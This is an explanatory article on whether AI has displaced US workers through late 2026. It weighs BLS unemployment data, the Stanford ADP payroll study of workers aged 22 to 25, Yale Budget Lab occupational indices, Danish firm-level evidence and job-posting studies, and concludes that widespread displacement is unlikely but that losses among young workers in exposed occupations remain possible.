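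## Employment and unemployment data through late 2026

Executives' expectations are a poor guide to employment, which the government measures every month. The US unemployment rate was 3.6% in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 4.3% in March 2026, just before Marcus's article appeared. It had fallen to 4.0% by November 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). That is far below the 10–20% Amodei warned of.

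### Lower unemployment without more jobs

The unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point in a year, but not because more people were working.

| Measure | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| People with jobs | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Labor force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million |
| Share of people aged 16 and over in the labor force | 62.5% | 61.8% |
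| Unemployment rate of college graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |

The labor force, which is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, shrank by a million people over the year, and this accounts for the whole fall in unemployment. If 62.5% of people were still in the labor force, and all the extra ones were unemployed, the unemployment rate would be about 5.1%.

That is a worst case, because many people who leave the labor force retire or go back to school, and the bureau's yearly updates to its population estimates can shift these totals even if nobody's situation changes. The share of people in the labor force has also barely moved since January. The number who want a job but aren't looking for one fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million, so there is no sign that more office workers are giving up on finding work.

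A separate survey of employers found that they cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Over the previous 12 months they had added an average of 67,000 a month. The economist Dean Baker argues in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) that even the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is probably enough to keep unemployment from rising, because near-zero net immigration leaves the country with few additional workers to employ.

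Employment in finance, insurance and real estate, an industry that uses a lot of AI, has fallen by 129,000 since May 2025. That is one hint of trouble, but if AI were destroying office jobs on a large scale, college graduates should be doing worse than everyone else. Their unemployment rate fell by half a percentage point over the year, the same drop as for all workers aged 25 and over.

### Recent graduates

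Those figures leave out people under 25, who are looking for the entry-level jobs Amodei was talking about. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026. They chose the summer because graduates' unemployment is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year employers used enough AI for an effect to be visible.

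The analysis found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise compared with either older graduates or young people without a degree. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one raised the unemployment rate by almost two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026. The government survey used includes few recent graduates in any one month, so the analysis could have missed a moderate increase.

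*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau paper, found that among new graduates whose college majors were the most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

Both results could be right. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer but works in a shop counts as employed, so her lower pay reduces average earnings without raising unemployment. An average for all graduates also dilutes any change among those from the most exposed majors.

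### The Yale Budget Lab and the mix of occupations

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks the share of workers in each occupation. In October 2025, its researchers compared those shares with the shares 33 months earlier, around the release of ChatGPT. They reasoned that if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would be working in the occupations most at risk. They found instead that the labor market was broadly stable, as one of them explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*.

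The usual way to measure a change in the mix of occupations is to add up how far each occupation's share has moved, in either direction, and divide by two. Suppose 40% of a town's workers are clerks, 30% are cooks and 30% are nurses, and some years later the shares are 35%, 31% and 34%. The shares have moved by 5, 1 and 4 points, a total of 10, and half of that is 5. So at least 5% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

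The mix is always changing, so a figure of 5% means little without a comparison. For comparison, the Budget Lab uses earlier technologies, including the personal computer and the internet, according to Workplace Insight's *Yale study finds little evidence that AI is taking people’s jobs*. The Budget Lab's newest analysis, dated October 14, 2026, again found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026)).

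This is good evidence against sudden, widespread displacement. It is less reassuring about the longer term, because computers eventually eliminated most typing pools, with little sign of this in their first few years. The index can also miss harm to a small occupation or to one age group. If an occupation employs 0.2% of workers and half of them lose their jobs, the index rises by only about 0.1 points. If software companies stop hiring 23-year-olds but hire enough 40-year-olds to keep the number of programmers the same, the index doesn't change.

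### Young workers in the Stanford payroll study

The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for that second pattern. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), they found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. People were still citing this figure in May 2026. In August, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) released a revised version with data through June.

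The data come from ADP, the largest US payroll company. The main sample follows a fixed set of firms, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021. The economists sort occupations into five groups by exposure, using the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that supplied the theoretical figures in Anthropic's chart. They compare young workers in the two most exposed groups with those in the other three.

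Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by 10% in the less exposed ones. For every 100 young people who worked in the more exposed occupations in 2022, there were 89 in 2026, 19% fewer than the 110 there would have been if employment had grown as fast as in the less exposed occupations.

The 16% and 19% figures aren't directly comparable, because the 16% came from a statistical model that adjusted for conditions at each firm. By the simpler measure used for the 19%, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it grew four percentage points in 11 months.

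Older workers did not follow the same pattern. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The gap was smaller among people in their late twenties. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4%, compared with an average of 6%. The economists conclude that displacement has not been widespread.

The young workers who already had jobs mostly kept them. Since 2022 they have become less likely to leave, even in the occupations most exposed to AI, but hiring in those occupations has fallen further than elsewhere. Massenkoff and McCrory had found tentative signs of this hiring slowdown. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, mention suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

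Newer data show the decline continuing but not speeding up. Richardson reports in *Canaries Dashboard*, ADP's monthly update, that employment of young workers in highly exposed jobs was 3% lower in July 2026 than a year earlier. July was the 34th month in a row with a yearly decline. The June decline was larger, at 4.3%, according to ADP Research.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which uses the same payroll data, breaks the figures down by sex. In its October update, employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI had fallen over the previous year by 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men. But young women's employment had also fallen by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth, where AI is very unlikely to be the reason.

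### Interest rates, overhiring and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, so higher borrowing costs could explain the slowdown in hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that occupations exposed to AI are, on the whole, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction jobs, for example, depend heavily on cheap loans but have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked and started to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods, so it may miss how much higher rates hurt software companies in 2022.

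Technology companies also hired too many people during the pandemic, as Block did. And from 2022, US tax law made companies spread their deductions for software development over several years, which made programmers more expensive. But the gap hardly changes when the economists leave out technology firms or computer occupations, which suggests that neither factor is the main cause. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in July 2025, and the gap has widened since.

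Adjusting for education makes much more difference. The following estimates compare workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed fifth.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
| Remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 points |
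| All of these | −8 points |

The last estimate has a margin of error of about 11 points, so it is consistent with both no effect and the full 18 points.

It is unclear whether the estimates should be adjusted for education. People who are 22 to 25 now were in high school or college during the pandemic. If they learned less as a result, employers may be avoiding hiring them for jobs that require a degree, which also tend to be more exposed to AI. In that case the smaller, adjusted estimate is better. But AI may be good at the things people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect from the estimate. Exposed occupations that need few graduates have also lost young workers, which poor schooling can't easily explain.

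A general hiring freeze is another possible explanation. When employers neither hire nor fire, newcomers suffer but people who already have jobs don't. Occupations exposed to AI have more 22-year-old newcomers because they more often require college. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap among 18- to 21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, so a freeze probably isn't the whole explanation either.

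Timing is a bigger problem for the view that AI is to blame. Young workers in the most exposed occupations did unusually well early in the pandemic, gaining 13 points on those in the least exposed by mid-2020. They had lost that advantage by November 2022 and have since fallen another 17 points behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that a return to normal would have stopped in 2022. But these workers lost about 0.45 points a month in the two and a half years before ChatGPT and 0.4 points a month afterwards, so the decline didn't accelerate after its release. With the fullest set of adjustments, the Stanford lab finds that the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and it attributes the earlier part mostly to other causes.

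ADP's customers may also be unusual. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a very large government survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both sources show similar gaps, of more than 20 points, in professional services, information and finance, but they differ on education, health care and government. Young people who would once have joined a bank may therefore be working in hospitals and schools, many of which aren't in the ADP sample.

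The strongest evidence for AI as a cause is that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people let Claude do the task by itself. It did not fall in the same way in occupations where Claude mainly helps people do the task, and older workers' employment grew there. Neither interest rates nor remote work would be expected to cause this difference. However, the distinction relies on Anthropic's usage data, and Yin and Ogut showed how much results can depend on whose conversations a researcher counts.

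Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They say the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring, which produced the old 16% figure, have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They accept that this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the gap AI caused. AI probably explains some of the gap, and more of the part since 2024 than of the part before.

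### Danish firms, US job postings and wages

Comparing occupations can't show whether the firms that use AI are the ones that stop hiring. *AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, could test this because the Danish government asks firms about AI and records every wage payment. The study compared employment at each firm that first used AI in 2023 with that firm's earlier employment trend.

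By late 2025, employment at firms that adopted AI had fallen 11% further below its earlier trend than employment at firms that didn't. The whole gap came from adopters with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees. They hired fewer people rather than dismissing more, and wages did not change. Employment in occupations exposed to AI was 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

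This is better causal evidence than the Stanford gap, but it isn't proof. A firm that plans to cut costs may adopt AI as part of that plan, and comparing the firm with its own past won't separate the effect of AI from the effect of the cost cutting. The 7% shortfall in occupations with little exposure suggests that some of these firms had other problems. The effect is also too small to show up in total Danish employment. Exposed industries shrank, but Bonin and colleagues attribute only about a quarter of that decline to AI adoption.

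In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Tsyvinski (2026) compared the use of AI agents with 34.8 million job postings by publicly traded US companies. He measured each company's exposure to agents by how closely its share price moved with weekly agent use across more than 400 AI models. A difference of one standard deviation in exposure, roughly the gap between an average company and one more exposed than five-sixths of the others, was associated with 2.1% lower growth in postings over the following six months and 3.2% over nine. The reduction was mainly in non-senior jobs. Use of AI in general had no such relationship once he accounted for agents.

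The measure of exposure is indirect, since a company's shares may rise and fall with AI use because investors treat it as a technology stock, whether or not it uses agents. A job posting also may not lead to a hire. But the pattern matches the Stanford and Danish results on the most important point, that employers adjust by not filling junior posts.

Edlich and Slok, of the investment firm Apollo, found the opposite combination in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026). Employment in occupations with heavy AI use showed no detectable change through 2025, but real wage growth after 2023 was 6.7% lower. Service workers had the biggest reduction, 24.3%, while top earners had no significant reduction. This is strange because AI is used mostly by well-paid office staff. Low-paid workers got unusually large raises during the labor shortage of 2021 and 2022, and their slower wage growth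 afterwards may reflect the end of that shortage. The Stanford study, which has far more detailed data, found little difference in base pay.

### Why the national rate can hide severe losses

One percentage point of unemployment in a labor force of 170.5 million is 1.7 million people. Suppose that labor force includes 500,000 young programmers and translators, of whom 5%, or 25,000, are unemployed. AI then puts another 150,000 of them out of work, and none finds another job or stops looking.

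| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed young programmers and translators | 25,000 | 175,000 |
| Their unemployment rate | 5% | 35% |
| National unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.1% |

For this group, the result is worse than the Great Depression was for American workers as a whole, but the national rate rises by only 0.09 percentage points. The government estimates unemployment from a sample of households, so it can't distinguish a monthly change that small from chance. If half of the 150,000 find work in shops or go back to school, the rise is about 0.04 points and may disappear when the rate is rounded.

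People aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP data in 2022, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. By the same arithmetic, if the Stanford gap were the same across the whole country, the shortfall would be about 0.9% of US jobs, or 1.4 million. That is almost certainly too high. ADP's customers employ more people in exposed occupations than other firms do, and the gap in the American Community Survey is much smaller. The calculation also counts some people twice, because a young worker who becomes a home health aide instead of taking a call center job lowers employment in the more exposed group and raises it in the less exposed group. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample fell by only 2%.

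### How large an effect the data can rule out

The data through November 2026 make a net loss of several million jobs to AI very unlikely. The unemployment rate is 0.4 percentage points higher than when ChatGPT came out, a difference of about 700,000 people. AI could have displaced more people than that if some found new work or left the labor force, or if growth elsewhere, such as in data center construction, added jobs. Those offsets would have to be enormous to hide five million losses, though much smaller ones could hide 300,000. The job cuts that employers blamed on AI this year amount to less than a tenth of a point of unemployment. These figures support Marcus's statement in October that the effects were more modest than some had expected.

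Experienced workers in exposed occupations have also been safe so far. For people aged 35 to 40, the Stanford study estimates a gap of zero between the most and least exposed occupations, with a margin of error of six points. So through June 2026, AI had probably not reduced their relative employment at these firms by more than about 6%. Massenkoff and McCrory's test rules out a rise in unemployment much above one point among the most exposed quarter of workers.

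The data don't rule out a serious effect on employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations. At large, established firms, this group could have nearly a fifth fewer jobs than it would have had without AI, but the data are also consistent with a much smaller loss.

These figures are least informative about freelancers, although the Remote Labor Index suggests that AI now competes directly for much of their work. Payroll data excludes them. The household survey counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the week as employed, and that can include an illustrator who has lost two-thirds of her clients. The number of people working part-time because they can't get more hours would be a better sign, and it fell by 384,000 in November to 4.5 million. But that total covers all occupations, so a few thousand illustrators would not change it noticeably.

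### How long a new model takes to affect the figures

Even perfect employment data for November 2026 would show little of the effect of the AI available that month. Suppose an insurance company starts testing Claude Fable 5.2 this winter and decides in the spring to hire 10 trainee claims handlers instead of the usual 40. The trainees would start in September 2027, so the 30 missing jobs would first affect the employment figures published that October, almost a year after the model came out.

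Real cases suggest a similar or longer delay. Danish adopters were 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. Tsyvinski also looked at Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's programming agent released in late September 2025. Over the following six months, growth in job postings was 4.7% lower at companies one standard deviation more exposed to agents. Postings fall before employment does because companies advertise jobs before filling them.

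The Stanford data end in June 2026, the month Anthropic released Fable 5, the first model to complete more than a tenth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The data therefore measure the effect of much weaker systems, as do nearly all the other studies.

First estimates can also be badly wrong. In October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 29,000 jobs in September (EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026)). It later raised the figure to 60,000, then cut it to 3,000 in December. In January 2027, it will revise its unemployment figures for the past five years.

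People who forecast mass displacement can't cite the delay forever, though. If agents like those of late 2026 can replace junior office workers on a large scale, job postings should fall sharply during 2027, and by 2028 young workers' employment should be falling much faster than 3% or 4% a year.
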